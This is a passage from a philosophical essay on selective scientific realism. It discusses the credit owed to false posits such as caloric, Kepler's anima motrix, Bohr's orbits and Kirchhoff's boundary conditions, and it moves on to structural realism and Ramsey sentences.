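In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Chang (2003) rejects Psillos's account of caloric. He argues that beliefs about caloric as a material substance, which later theories gave up, were central to the caloric theory's successes. Laplace's paper gives him some support, since latent caloric is part of its reasoning. Whewell also thought that Laplace's wider hypothesis about gases depended entirely on heat being material. The realist can reply that Laplace used caloric to explain why compression warms air, but that the speed of sound depends only on the fact that compression warms air. Lyons adds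 that Chang is mainly interested in what caloric explained, and that it is unclear whether these explanations count as novel predictions.

This reply works for the correction in general but not for the figure of 346. Laplace had no direct measurement of γ. He worked it out from an experiment by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had cooled equal volumes of air at different pressures and measured the heat that came out. At 1.36 times the pressure, they got 1.24 times the heat. Laplace assumed that the heat contained in a quantity of air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume, and from this he obtained

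γ = (1.36 − 1) / (1.24 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.24 = 1.5

The assumption treats air as holding a definite quantity of heat, as it would if heat were a fluid, and physicists no longer think that it does. The measurement was also wrong. At 1.36 times the pressure, the same volume holds 1.36 times as much air, and Victor Regnault later showed that each gram gives off practically the same heat at either pressure, so the experiment should have given about 1.36 instead of 1.24. Laplace's method would then have made γ equal to 0.36/0.36, or 1, leaving no correction to Newton's speed.

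So the close agreement of 1816 came from a false assumption and a faulty measurement whose errors happened to offset each other. As with the lens, the verdict depends on which success we mean. Laplace's general result did not need caloric, and it has lasted. With the modern value of γ, about 1.40, it gives 334 metres per second, very close to the true speed. His figure of 346 did depend on thinking of heat as a fluid. A realist can fairly call that figure lucky, especially since Laplace already knew the speed he hoped to reach, but must then admit that a false posit can lead to a rather precise success by luck.

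Philosophers have also argued about how firmly the caloric theorists Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat was a substance. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, thinks that ordinary historical standards can settle this. But knowing what the theorists believed would not settle which assumptions their derivations used. A scientist can rely on an assumption he doubts, or firmly believe one that his derivations don't need, as Fresnel did with the ether. The fact that physicists have stopped using the word "caloric" also settles little, because dropping a term can hide the continuity between an old theory and a new one, as Myrvold (2019) points out in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*.

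### Lyons's attack on the replacement clause

Lyons thinks the replacement clause is irrelevant to credit. Kitcher and Psillos want to credit the posits that produced a success, and whether a posit did so doesn't depend on whether another hypothesis could have produced the same success. But under Psillos's test, latent caloric gets no credit, however much it helped Laplace.

Perhaps the clause is meant to exclude posits that scientists used only by accident, when something else would have worked equally well. Lyons replies that the word "available" makes the clause unsuitable for this purpose. Scientists with a successful theory have little reason to look for substitutes for its parts, so the lack of an available substitute may itself be an accident.

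Lyons also finds the clause too vague to apply. It does not specify whether a replacement has to be available when scientists propose the theory, when they derive the prediction, when somebody confirms it, or at any time afterwards. It also leaves open whether the replacement may spoil the theory's other successful predictions, and whether it must be consistent with posits that this derivation doesn't need but another does. Psillos's list of restrictions ends with "etc." Lyons adds that Psillos never applied the test to his own historical examples after stating it.

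Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, gives realists a partial answer. (PMI stands for pessimistic meta-induction, another name for the pessimistic induction.) To deal with a historical counterexample, they need to show only that the false posit did not deserve belief. They don't have to identify the posits that did. In the case of sound, they need one good replacement for latent caloric, not rules for all possible replacements. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know which parts of present-day physics to believe, and Kyle Stanford complains that realists can pick out the right parts only in hindsight.

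The charge of irrelevance is only half right. Take the earlier example in which E raised the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.71, and add a rival, H*, which also starts at 0.2 and entails E but cannot be true together with H. If both are false, E has a chance of 0.1. Then

P(H | E) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.43

The rival doesn't change how scientists reached the prediction, but it greatly weakens the reason the prediction gives them to believe H. So replacements matter to a realist, who wants to know what to believe. But a replacement's importance depends on how plausible it is, not on whether anyone had thought of it at the time, so Lyons is right to object to "available". Vickers and the philosopher Mario Alai have suggested fixing this by considering only replacements that are weaker claims already contained in H.

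### Kepler's spinning sun

Lyons would drop the clause and credit everything that actually led scientists to the prediction. He accepts that this includes mystical beliefs, weak analogies, mistaken calculations and invalid reasoning. He then argues that realism fails this test, and his main example is Johannes Kepler, who believed that:

- planets move only when something forces them to;
- the sun is divine and stands at the centre of the world;
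- the sun pushes the planets round their orbits;
- it does this by means of rays, which he called the *anima motrix*, or moving spirit;
- the push gets weaker in proportion to the distance from the sun.

If rays from the sun carry the planets round, Kepler reasoned, then the rays must be going round too, and so must the sun. In a book published in 1609 he predicted that:

- the sun rotates;
- it turns in the same direction as the planets;
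- it turns in the plane of the ecliptic, which is the plane of the Earth's orbit;
- it turns faster than any planet goes round it.

The last prediction also depended on the push weakening with distance, which explained why the nearer planets move faster. In 1611 and 1612 Johannes Fabricius and Galileo saw spots moving across the sun and concluded that it rotates. The sun's equator rotates once in about 25 days, while Mercury, the fastest planet, takes 88 days to orbit the sun. The equator is tilted by only about 7° from the ecliptic. If all directions had been equally likely for the sun's axis, the chance of its matching Kepler's prediction this closely, with the spin in the right direction, would have been about one in 250. Yet physicists now reject all five of his premises.

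A realist can reasonably set aside the sun's divinity, because it only gave Kepler a reason to look to the sun for the cause of the planets' motion, much as the eye gave Hall and Dollond a reason to try two kinds of glass. But the derivation still needs something that comes from the sun, turns with it and carries the planets along, and nothing like that exists. Kepler is therefore a problem even for realists who count only the posits inside the derivation.

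The estimate of one in 250 was wrong. Astronomers now think that the sun and the planets formed out of a single rotating cloud, so they were always likely to turn the same way. Kepler's prediction was likely to come true even though the sun doesn't push the planets, but he had no way of knowing this. Someone in 1612 who worked out the odds as if the sun's axis could point anywhere would have put far too much trust in the *anima motrix*.

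### Is Lyons fair to the realist?

Lyons points out that Kepler's beliefs about the sun's push also led him to his law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To derive it, Kepler assumed circular orbits, which he later gave up, and added up distances by a method he knew was inexact. Newton used Kepler's laws in working out his law of gravity, and in 1846 astronomers used that law to find Neptune. Lyons concludes that the *anima motrix* deserves part of the credit for finding Neptune.

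This stretches responsibility too far. Realists think true premises explain a success because a prediction validly derived from them must also be true. Kepler's laws can be checked against the positions of the planets, and once they pass, how Kepler thought of them no longer matters for Newton's purposes. A chemist might get a correct formula from a dream, and nobody would take the formula's success as evidence that the dream was true. Lyons remarks that astronomers in Newton's day did not regard Kepler's laws as established, but whatever they made of the evidence for the laws, that evidence did not have to depend on the *anima motrix*.

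Lyons has a stronger argument against realists who discount a prediction reached by an invalid step on the grounds that it came true by luck. He argues that the no-miracles argument was supposed to show that such luck does not happen, so realists cannot assume this when someone is testing their argument against history. That is a good reply to anyone who holds that only truth can explain a novel success. Realists who allow exceptions, as Mizrahi does, can accept some luck, provided there isn't too much of it.

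Neptune is also a better example for Lyons than the *anima motrix*. Urbain Leverrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the disturbances in Uranus's orbit. Both came close to the right place in the sky, but the orbits and masses they gave the planet were badly wrong.

| | Leverrier | Adams | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
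| Average distance from the sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 35.7 | 50 | 17 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circular orbit) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Error in the predicted position | 0.9° | 2.5° | |

Both men derived their predictions from these numbers, so the numbers were more than a source of inspiration. The predictions worked because the errors in the numbers partly cancelled. For instance, Leverrier's orbit was too large on average, but it was also too elongated, which brought the planet in to about 33 astronomical units from the Sun in 1846.

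Lyons (2016), in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, adds examples from the twentieth century. In 1917 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter used a model of a static universe without matter to predict that light from very distant objects would be shifted towards the red, because atoms would seem to vibrate more slowly the further away they were. By 1923 astronomers had found the shift in 36 spiral nebulae, and Edwin Hubble still had de Sitter's effect in mind when he published his famous 1929 paper. Cosmologists now explain the shift by the expansion of space. Like Kepler, de Sitter actually used false premises to make a novel prediction.

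Another of these examples counts against Lyons's own rule. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations of general relativity for a single, perfectly round body that does not rotate. Physicists used his solution to predict how much the sun bends starlight. One of their premises was therefore that the sun does not rotate, although Kepler had correctly predicted that it does. Lyons counts this premise as one more false posit behind a great success. But physicists knew that the sun rotates, and they left the rotation out because it makes almost no difference to the result. The sensible conclusion is that scientists can use a premise to make a successful prediction without the success giving anyone a reason to believe the premise.

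### Used or irreplaceable

Much of the disagreement between Lyons and Psillos comes from treating two properties of a posit as one. A posit was used if scientists relied on it to reach the prediction, and irreplaceable if they could not have reached the prediction from any reasonable alternative. Laplace used latent caloric to derive the correction to the speed of sound, but it was replaceable. Lyons calls a posit responsible for a success if it was used, while Psillos calls it indispensable only if it was also irreplaceable. Both views are therefore consistent with Laplace having relied on caloric when he could have done without it.

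Realists have good reason to prefer the stricter standard, but it is hard to tell when a posit meets it. In 1609 nobody seems to have had another good way to derive the sun's rotation. If "available" means available at the time, the *anima motrix* passes Psillos's test and deserves belief. If it includes later ideas, the *anima motrix* fails, because in the eighteenth century Kant and Laplace proposed that the sun and planets had formed from one cloud. The second verdict is right, but Kepler's contemporaries could not have reached it by studying his derivation.

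The looser standard has a worse problem, since it can require contradictory beliefs. Leverrier and Adams each used their own figures, and both found the planet. If a posit deserved belief just because it was used, the discovery of Neptune would support a planet of 35.7 Earth masses and also one of 50. Each man's figures could have replaced the other's with little loss, so the success cannot have depended on either set. Both calculations put a planet in roughly the right direction and had it pull on Uranus about as strongly as Neptune does. That shared claim is weaker than the one either man made.

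## Reducing a used claim to what the derivation needs

The search for Neptune needed only the weaker claim on which Leverrier's and Adams's figures agreed. Several philosophers think realists should ask how much of each used posit the success required.

Vickers borrows his simplest example from the philosopher Juha Saatsi. Some people crowd into a lift. One of them thinks that they are 50 kg too heavy for it and predicts that it won't move. It doesn't, but they are really 70 kg too heavy. The prediction came from a false figure, but nobody would call its success a miracle, because it follows just as well from the claim that the load is too heavy. Vickers has also imagined a doctor who knows that the adenovirus is going round and uses this to predict how a patient's symptoms will develop. The patient has a different cold virus, but the prediction still comes true. The doctor needed to believe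 only that the patient had one of the cold viruses.

Vickers concludes that a success gives no reason to believe a whole posit if the posit worked only because it entails a weaker claim that, together with the other premises, is enough for that step of the derivation. Similarly, Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, counts a hypothesis as essential to a prediction only if no proper part of it is enough to derive the same prediction. Alai uses Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than an explanation requires, to answer Lyons's charge that replacements are irrelevant to credit.

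Probabilities show what is right about the rule. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the lift's load is too heavy, and that if it is, there is a 0.02 chance that the excess is 50 kg to the nearest kilogram. The 50 kg figure then starts with a probability of 0.01. If the lift fails to move only when overloaded, its failure to move raises the probability of "too heavy" to 1 and of "50 kg too heavy" to 0.02. The figure is slightly more probable than before, but only because the weaker claim is more probable, and it is still almost certainly wrong.

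### Bohr and the helium lines

The atoms of each element give off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as bright lines in a spectrum. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained hydrogen's lines by supposing that its one electron circles the nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits and gives off light when it drops to a lower one. In present-day quantum mechanics, electrons do not follow orbits. But Bohr's theory led to a very accurate prediction about helium. *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (Vickers 2012) examines this prediction in detail.

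In the version that Bohr presented at the end of 1913, he started from a formula that spectroscopists had already found by measurement:

frequency = R × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, and R is the Rydberg constant. Bohr then calculated R from more basic quantities:

1. The energy that an electron loses in a drop equals the frequency of the light multiplied by Planck's constant, h. The allowed energies must therefore be −hR/n².
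2. When n is large, the allowed energies lie close together, and a drop from n to n − 1 gives light with a frequency of about 2R/n³. (At n = 10,000 this is off by only 0.015%.)
3. Older physics also gives a frequency for this light, equal to the number of times per second that the electron goes round. For an electron of mass m, charge −e and energy E, and a nucleus with Z units of charge, frequency² = 2|E|³ / (π²mZ²e⁴).
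4. Bohr required the two frequencies to agree when n is large. Putting hR/n² in place of |E| and solving for R gives

R = 2π²mZ²e⁴ / h³

For hydrogen, Z is 1, and the result was within 1% of the measured constant. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons is much like a hydrogen atom, except that Z is 2. Since R is proportional to Z², Bohr predicted the same pattern of lines at four times the frequency.

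The British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the ratio was 4.0016, and that the difference from 4 was too large to be an error of measurement. Bohr replied that the simple calculation treats the nucleus as infinitely heavy. A real nucleus moves slightly as the electron pulls on it. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass with the reduced mass, mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the corrected ratio is

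4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) ≈ 4.00163

Einstein said that Bohr's theory "must then be right". The success was novel in both senses, because Bohr had not used the helium lines to build the theory, and spectroscopists had not yet seen some of them.

Bohr assumed that the electron moves only in certain orbits, each with its own energy. This entails that the electron can have only certain energies, which is all that the first two steps of the derivation use. In 2000, the philosopher John Norton rewrote the derivation with energies in place of orbits, using premises compatible with modern quantum mechanics. A realist can then say that the credited content of Bohr's posit, the part that the success gives reason to believe, includes at most the energies.

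Vickers sees two places where the derivation may still depend on the orbits. The third step uses the frequency of an orbiting electron, and the correction for the moving nucleus seems to make sense only if something is orbiting it. He warns that having mostly true premises would not help, because a prediction that also needs a radically false premise does not follow from the true ones alone.

Realists can answer both points. The third step needs only the relation between energy and frequency when n is large, and quantum mechanics gives the same relation there. The correction needs only that the electron and the nucleus have equal and opposite momenta of magnitude p. Their kinetic energies then add to p²/2m + p²/2M, which is the kinetic energy of a single particle with the reduced mass and momentum p. This is true whether or not anything follows an orbit, and physicists still make the same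 correction.

### How far the weakening can go

The criterion needs a limit, because weaker claims are too easy to find. Any claim P entails "P or Q", for any Q. For example, "Neptune pulls on Uranus" entails "Either Neptune pulls on Uranus or an angel pushes Uranus exactly as Neptune would". The weaker claim predicts the path of Uranus equally well. If that were enough to deny credit to the original claim, the path of Uranus would give no reason to believe in Neptune. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

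The weakest replacement for H is a conditional. If H and A together entail a prediction, then H alone entails "If A is true, the prediction is true", and this conditional and A together still entail the prediction. In the lift example, A could be the rule that overloaded lifts don't move, and the conditional would be "If overloaded lifts don't move, this one won't". Someone could believe that without any opinion about the load. A critic could use the same method to replace any posit about unobservable things with a conditional about what people will observe.

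Vickers replies that his criterion requires more than entailment. The posit must have contributed to the derivation in virtue of entailing the weaker claim, and the astronomers' posit did not contribute in virtue of entailing something about angels, which had no part in their reasoning. Vickers admits that explaining "in virtue of" would raise difficult questions of logic and metaphysics. The scientists' thoughts cannot settle when the phrase applies, because the doctor may never have thought "one of the cold viruses" either.

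Alai relies on the philosopher Stephen Yablo's account of when one claim is part of another. Roughly, the part must follow from the whole without introducing a new subject. The disjunction introduces angels, and the conditional about lifts introduces movement, whereas "The load is too heavy" is still about the weight of the load. This account is more promising than Gemes's definition, which would exclude "The load is too heavy" along with the bad replacements, because that claim could be true if the load were 70 kg too heavy, which the original claim rules out. But it is harder to judge what a claim is about in quantum theory than in the lift example.

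P can also be replaced with "Everything happens as if P", which passes almost any test of this kind because P entails it and it is enough for every prediction that P yields. Vickers suggests that the words "as if" contribute nothing scientifically, so the part of the claim that does contribute is still P. Many antirealists would disagree, since they accept that everything happens as if P and see no need to accept P itself.

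Vickers himself raises another difficulty and leaves it open. Sometimes one can weaken either of two premises, but not both. Suppose someone believes that a load weighs 600 kg and that the lift's limit is 500 kg. It still follows that the lift is overloaded if we weaken the first belief to "The load weighs more than 550 kg", or the second to "The limit is below 580 kg". It does not follow if we weaken both, because the load might be 560 kg and the limit 570 kg. The criterion seems to deny credit to both original premises, although the prediction fails when both are replaced.

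The solution is to weaken the premises jointly. Together they entail that the load exceeds the limit, which is all the prediction needs. Neither premise entails this alone, so the credit belongs to the pair. The same is true of Leverrier's distance and eccentricity, whose errors partly cancelled. A realist who accepts this solution must give up the idea that each premise has its own credited part.

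Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, worries that weakening removes too much even when done properly. Atomic theory explains both Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water, and the fixed proportions in which chemicals combine. Explaining the motion requires only small particles that knock against the grains, and explaining the proportions requires only units that combine in fixed numbers. Neither explanation needs the claim that the same atoms do both, so a realist who considers one derivation at a time would not credit that claim. Yet it unifies the theory, and few realists would want to give it up.

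Peters proposes starting with a theory's confirmed results and adding any posit that entails more of those results than scientists needed to construct it. For instance, the claim that light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel accounts for both the behaviour of polarised light and how much light glass reflects, so it deserves belief. The ether does not qualify because it adds no further results. But Peters admits that "more" is hard to define, since a general law can have infinitely many consequences.

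A realist can also meet the objection without a new rule, by looking for a success that needs the unifying claim. Around 1910 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The estimates came from Brownian motion, radioactivity and several other phenomena, and most were between 6 and 7 × 10²³. If each phenomenon involved a different kind of particle, we would have no reason to expect this agreement. Peters is right that a single derivation can be too small a unit, but a realist may be able to fix this by including the derivations that connect the others.

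### Kirchhoff's opening in the screen

In 1882 the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff published a theory of diffraction, the way that light spreads out and forms bright and dark fringes after passing through a small opening. He used a theorem about waves. If one knows a wave's amplitude at every point of a closed surface, and how quickly the amplitude changes in the direction perpendicular to that surface, one can calculate the wave anywhere inside. Kirchhoff chose a surface that ran along the back of the screen and across the opening, and assumed that:

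- in the opening, the light is just as it would be if there were no screen;
- directly behind the solid part of the screen, the amplitude and its rate of change are both zero.

These assumptions contradict each other. If a wave and its rate of change are both zero along any stretch of the screen, the wave must be zero everywhere, so no light would get through. Henri Poincaré noticed in 1892 that Kirchhoff's formula, applied at the screen, does not return the values Kirchhoff assumed there.

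Saatsi and Vickers (2011) explain in *Miraculous Success?* that the assumption about the opening is also badly wrong. The physicist Geoffrey Brooker used Maxwell's equations, the modern theory of light, to study a long slit in a very thin screen that conducts electricity perfectly. When the light's electric field points along the slit, its amplitude rises and falls considerably across the opening, whereas Kirchhoff had assumed it was constant.

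Yet his formula agrees almost perfectly with Maxwell's equations about the fringes, whichever way the electric field points, provided that the opening is several wavelengths wide and the observer is several wavelengths away from it. In many circumstances the formula is more accurate than the two most similar theories that are free of contradiction. It is less accurate close to the opening, and Mielenz notes that it misdescribes the flow of energy across the opening's plane.

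Brooker found out why the error does so little harm. The difference between the light that Kirchhoff assumed and the actual light is close to a ripple across the opening that repeats once every wavelength. A ripple with spacing d sends light off at an angle θ from the straight-ahead direction, where

sin θ = wavelength / d

If d equals the wavelength, sin θ is 1 and θ is 90°. The light from the ripple would travel along the screen, so it would never reach someone looking at the fringes from a distance.

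In a 2008 paper, Brooker used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into ripples of different spacings, to divide the conditions at the opening into "active" components that affect the distant fringes and "inactive" ones that don't. A realist could then apply the criterion by crediting Kirchhoff with only the active components.

Vickers thinks this fails because the components are a later mathematical construction that Kirchhoff's assumptions did not contain. He compares them to the terms of a sum that equals a car's weight. If the car weighs K/3, its weight can also be written as K/2 − K/4 + K/8 − K/16 and so on, but no part of the car has a negative weight. He concludes that the case is still open, because some other part of Kirchhoff's conditions may turn out to be both true and sufficient. The earlier paper with Saatsi therefore had not shown that Kirchhoff's success depended on a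 false claim.

The analogy shows that the components need not be separate physical things, but the weaker claim still meets the criterion, which requires only that it follow from the original claim. The light's amplitude at every point of the opening determines the size of every component, just as a list of daily temperatures determines their average. The average is not the temperature of any particular day, and it can be right even when many of the entries are wrong.

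The criterion saves the realist from believing something false about the light in the opening, but the main difficulty is that it leaves almost nothing about that light to believe. Each active component sends light in one direction, so the distant fringes show almost directly how large each component is. Saying that Kirchhoff was right about the active components is therefore close to saying that he was right about the fringes, and this can hardly explain how he got the fringes right.

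In 2011, Saatsi and Vickers had instead recommended accepting the case as an exception. In diffraction, many different conditions at the opening lead to nearly the same fringes, so a false assumption has an unusually good chance of giving the right answer. Physicists have no reason to expect the same tolerance for false assumptions when, for example, they infer the existence of atoms from Brownian motion. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on being able to identify which fields have this tolerance, and in 1882 nobody could have identified diffraction as one of them.

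### Rival premises and rotting matter

In 1966 Marchand and Wolf derived exactly Kirchhoff's formula from mutually consistent assumptions. They added light scattered from the edges of the opening, which gives the amplitude peaks and troughs much like those derived from Maxwell's equations. So two incompatible descriptions of the light in the opening lead to the same predictions.

Florian Boge uses conflicts like this to argue against selective realism in *Incompatibility and the pessimistic induction* (2021, PhilArchive). He argues that the posits responsible for different successes sometimes contradict each other and so cannot all be true, which leaves selective realism without a general explanation of why science succeeds. The argument doesn't depend on later scientists rejecting a theory, so a realist cannot answer it by pointing out what later theories have kept.

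Nuclear physics has a well-known conflict of this kind between two models that physicists still use. The liquid-drop model treats the particles in a nucleus as packed together like the molecules of a liquid, and it accounts well for the energy that fission releases. The shell model treats each particle as moving almost freely, and it explains why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are especially stable.

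The weaker-claim criterion gives realists a reply to the conflict between the liquid-drop and shell models. The liquid-drop calculation needs little more than that each particle attracts only its near neighbours, and the shell model needs only that the combined effect of these attractions is fairly smooth. Those two claims are compatible. But realists must work out a new reply for each conflict, and nothing guarantees that the weakened claims will be both compatible with each other and sufficient for the derivations.

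In *Against Selective Realism(s)*, Tulodziecki (2017) argues from history that even the refined criterion fails. Her example is the zymotic theory, a nineteenth-century view that attributed diseases such as cholera to a process like fermentation, which decaying matter could set off. William Farr, the English statistician who named these diseases "zymotic", found that cholera had killed far more people in the low-lying parts of London in 1849 than in the higher ones. He gave a formula relating the death rate to height above the Thames, and explained the pattern by the foul air near the river.

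A realist can weaken Farr's explanation to the claim that something harmful was more common in the low-lying districts. This was true, since many people there drank polluted river water. But like the active components in Kirchhoff's case, the weaker claim adds little to the figures it is supposed to explain. It leaves open whether the danger was in the air or in the water, which was what Londoners most needed to know.

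### Sommerfeld's formula

Under a powerful spectroscope some of hydrogen's lines turn out to be groups of lines very close together, which physicists call fine structure. Bohr's theory of 1913 did not account for it. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld extended the theory by allowing elliptical orbits and applying Einstein's special relativity to them. The electron's mass increases as it speeds up near the nucleus, and as a result the ellipse itself slowly turns. Orbits that would otherwise have had the same energy now have slightly different ones. Leaving out negligible terms, Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen is

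E = −(hR/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²) × (n/k − 3/4)]

where α is about 1/137 and k is a whole number from 1 to n that fixes the shape of the ellipse. When n is 2 there are two orbits, and their energies differ by α²/4 of the total, or about one part in 75,000. Friedrich Paschen's measurements agreed with the formula "most beautifully", as he wrote to Sommerfeld that year.

In 1928 Paul Dirac derived exactly the same energies as Sommerfeld from a quantum theory without orbits. Physicists now say that the electron's spin causes the fine structure, and Sommerfeld's electron had no spin. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

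Getting from energies to spectral lines also requires knowing which drops between orbits actually occur. Physicists tried several sets of rules for this between 1916 and 1926, none of them fully satisfactory. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, thinks this is a poor excuse for a realist to dismiss the success as incomplete. Nearly every theory has some anomalies, and leading physicists of the day thought these unimportant beside the success.

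In his 2012 paper, Vickers had argued that the search for a weaker claim was almost certain to fail here. If Sommerfeld's formula followed from the assumptions he shared with modern physics, those assumptions would also yield it in the modern theory, without spin. But modern physicists need spin to derive the fine structure, so the shared assumptions are not enough, and Sommerfeld's derivation must have depended on something false.

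By 2018 Vickers had changed his mind. Dirac got spin without assuming it, by making quantum mechanics consistent with relativity, just as Sommerfeld got the turning of the ellipse by applying relativity to Bohr's orbits. Vickers relies here on the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, who showed in 1983 that the two derivations run closely parallel. The turning of the ellipse has the same role in Sommerfeld's derivation as spin has in Dirac's.

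Vickers also looks for surplus content in the rules that Sommerfeld used to select the allowed orbits. These rules gave each orbit two whole numbers, one for its motion around the nucleus and one for its motion towards and away from it. A closer approximation to quantum mechanics adds a half to each number. Without relativity, this makes no difference to the energies, because they depend only on the sum of the two numbers, which is still a whole number. Sommerfeld's rules then worked only because they entail that the sum is a whole number, which makes this a clear case of joint weakening.

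It does not carry over to the fine structure, because the formula depends on k separately. Adding the halves changes the two values of k for n = 2 from 1 and 2 to 1/2 and 3/2. The difference in 2/k between the two orbits grows from 1 to 8/3, so the predicted energy gap is 8/3 times as wide as it should be. In 2003 the physicist Stefan Keppeler showed that including the effect of spin restores the correct formula. He took this as proof that Sommerfeld had made two errors that happened to cancel.

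Vickers objects that Keppeler used a theory halfway between classical and quantum mechanics, in which "spin" means something different. In Dirac's full theory, one cannot remove spin to see what difference it makes. This is a fair reason to doubt that there were two independent errors, but it does not give the realist the weaker claim they need. Vickers proposes replacing Sommerfeld's rules with a looser one that allows either integer or half-integer quantum numbers. In the fine-structure calculation, only integers give Sommerfeld's formula, so the looser rule is not enough to derive it.

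Vickers no longer thinks that realists should sort posits neatly into working and idle. He holds that Sommerfeld's success should have raised a physicist's confidence in the orbits a little, and in the theory's mathematical structure much more. He means the pattern that Biedenharn found in both derivations, which describes a turning ellipse in one theory and a spinning electron in the other.

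## Believing only the structure

Physicists still use Sommerfeld's formula, although they have given up his orbits. Structural realists generalize from cases like this and hold that we should believe the relations that a successful theory's equations express, but withhold judgement about what the related things are.

### Poincaré and the ruins of old theories

The rule began as a reply in a public dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French intellectuals in the 1890s declared science bankrupt because its theories kept failing. Some scientists answered that they had only ever promised to describe phenomena, and that those descriptions had not failed.

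Speaking to a congress of physicists in Paris in 1900, Henri Poincaré granted that the public saw abandoned theories as "ruins accumulated on ruins", but he thought that something could be saved from each one. Physicists once used Fresnel's equations to describe motion in the ether, for example, and now use the same equations to relate electrical quantities. Poincaré said that the old and new names stand for images, and that the real objects will always be hidden from us. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) he concluded that science can reach only the relations between things, though he did not doubt that the things exist.

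The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann saw a problem with keeping the equations while discarding the hypotheses behind them. If hypotheses are unsafe because earlier ones were rejected, equations are unsafe too, unless they have stayed the same. Physicists had also relied on atoms to construct some of the equations, so rejecting atoms removed part of the reason for trusting those equations. Most of the doubters accepted atoms within a decade or so, but a strict structural realist has to say that they had learned only how some unknown things are related.

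According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall revived Poincaré's idea in 1989 to resolve the impasse between the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. If Fresnel was right about the structure of light but wrong about its nature, then his success was no miracle, but history still gives us good reason not to believe everything a successful theory contains.

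### Fresnel's equations in two theories

When light in air meets a sheet of glass, some of it reflects and the rest enters the glass, where it travels in a slightly different direction. In the early 1820s Fresnel worked out how strong each part should be. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and let i′ be the corresponding angle inside the glass. The reflected amplitude, divided by the incoming one, is

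−sin(i − i′) / sin(i + i′)

for light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, and

−tan(i − i′) / tan(i + i′)

for light that vibrates within that plane. Squaring either ratio gives the fraction of the light's intensity that reflects.

Suppose that the light arrives almost head-on, and that the glass has a refractive index of 1.5, which means that light travels 1.5 times as fast in air. Both angles are then tiny, and i is 1.5 times i′. For tiny angles the sine and the tangent are proportional to the angle, so either formula gives

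−(1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1) = −0.2

The square of this is 0.04, so the surface reflects 4% of the light. At an angle of 56.3°, i and i′ add up to 90°, whose tangent is infinite, so the surface reflects none of the light that vibrates within the plane. It still reflects about 15% of the light that vibrates at right angles to the plane, which is why polarising sunglasses can remove glare.

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism leads to the same formulas, as the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed in 1875. But the symbols now stand for different things:

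| | Fresnel | Maxwell's theory today |
|---|---|---|
| What vibrates | Molecules of the ether | Electric and magnetic fields |
| The amplitude | How fast the molecules move, at most | The greatest strength of the electric field |
| Its square | Proportional to the energy of the moving ether | Proportional to the energy of the field |
| How glass differs from air | It contains denser ether | It responds more strongly to an electric field |
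| What must match at the surface | The ether's velocity along the surface | The electric field along the surface |

The change in meaning took longer than the table suggests. In *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, Wright (2017) complains that philosophers have badly distorted the history, since Maxwell and his followers still believed in an ether. He also stresses that Fresnel's laws hold only in particular circumstances.

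One such circumstance appears in the modern derivation, which gives Fresnel's formulas only if the two materials respond almost equally to magnetism, as air and glass do. For a material with the same refractive index as glass but twice its magnetic permeability, Maxwell's theory predicts that about 2% of light arriving head-on is reflected, while Fresnel's formula still gives 4%. Worrall's remark that the equations reappeared "entirely unchanged" is therefore true of ordinary transparent materials, but not of every material Maxwell's theory covers.

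A more serious reason for caution is that we can measure how much light a surface reflects. A later theory had to agree with those measurements, so it would have had to reproduce Fresnel's formulas, or something very close to them, even if both theories were wrong about what light is. The survival of the equations shows that Fresnel described the reflections correctly. To show that he was also right about something hidden, a structural realist has to identify a relation in Fresnel's theory that goes beyond the measured intensities.

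### Where weakening seems to lead

Selective realists of the other kind may also be forced to believe only structure. Vickers noticed this about his own rule, which denies credit to a posit if a weaker claim it entails is enough to derive the prediction. Someone can always propose the posit's mathematical structure as the weaker claim. If the structure is enough, it is the only part that deserves belief.

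The usual way to make "structure" exact comes from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed it in 1929. Take a toy theory about a box of rocks:

1. Every rock that glows contains radium.
2. Every rock that contains radium makes a Geiger counter click.

Suppose that we can observe the glow and the clicks, but not the radium. The theory predicts that every glowing rock will make the counter click. To form its Ramsey sentence, we join the two lines together, replace "contains radium" with a variable, and say that something fits:

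There is a property X such that every rock that glows has X, and every rock that has X makes a Geiger counter click.

In symbols, with G for glowing and C for causing clicks, this is

∃X [∀r (Gr → Xr) and ∀r (Xr → Cr)]

The Ramsey sentence follows from the theory and makes exactly the same observable predictions, so it seems to be what Vickers's rule requires. Worrall later adopted it as his account of what a theory's structure is. Someone who believes it must still believe that some property plays radium's role, but needn't take a view on which property that is.

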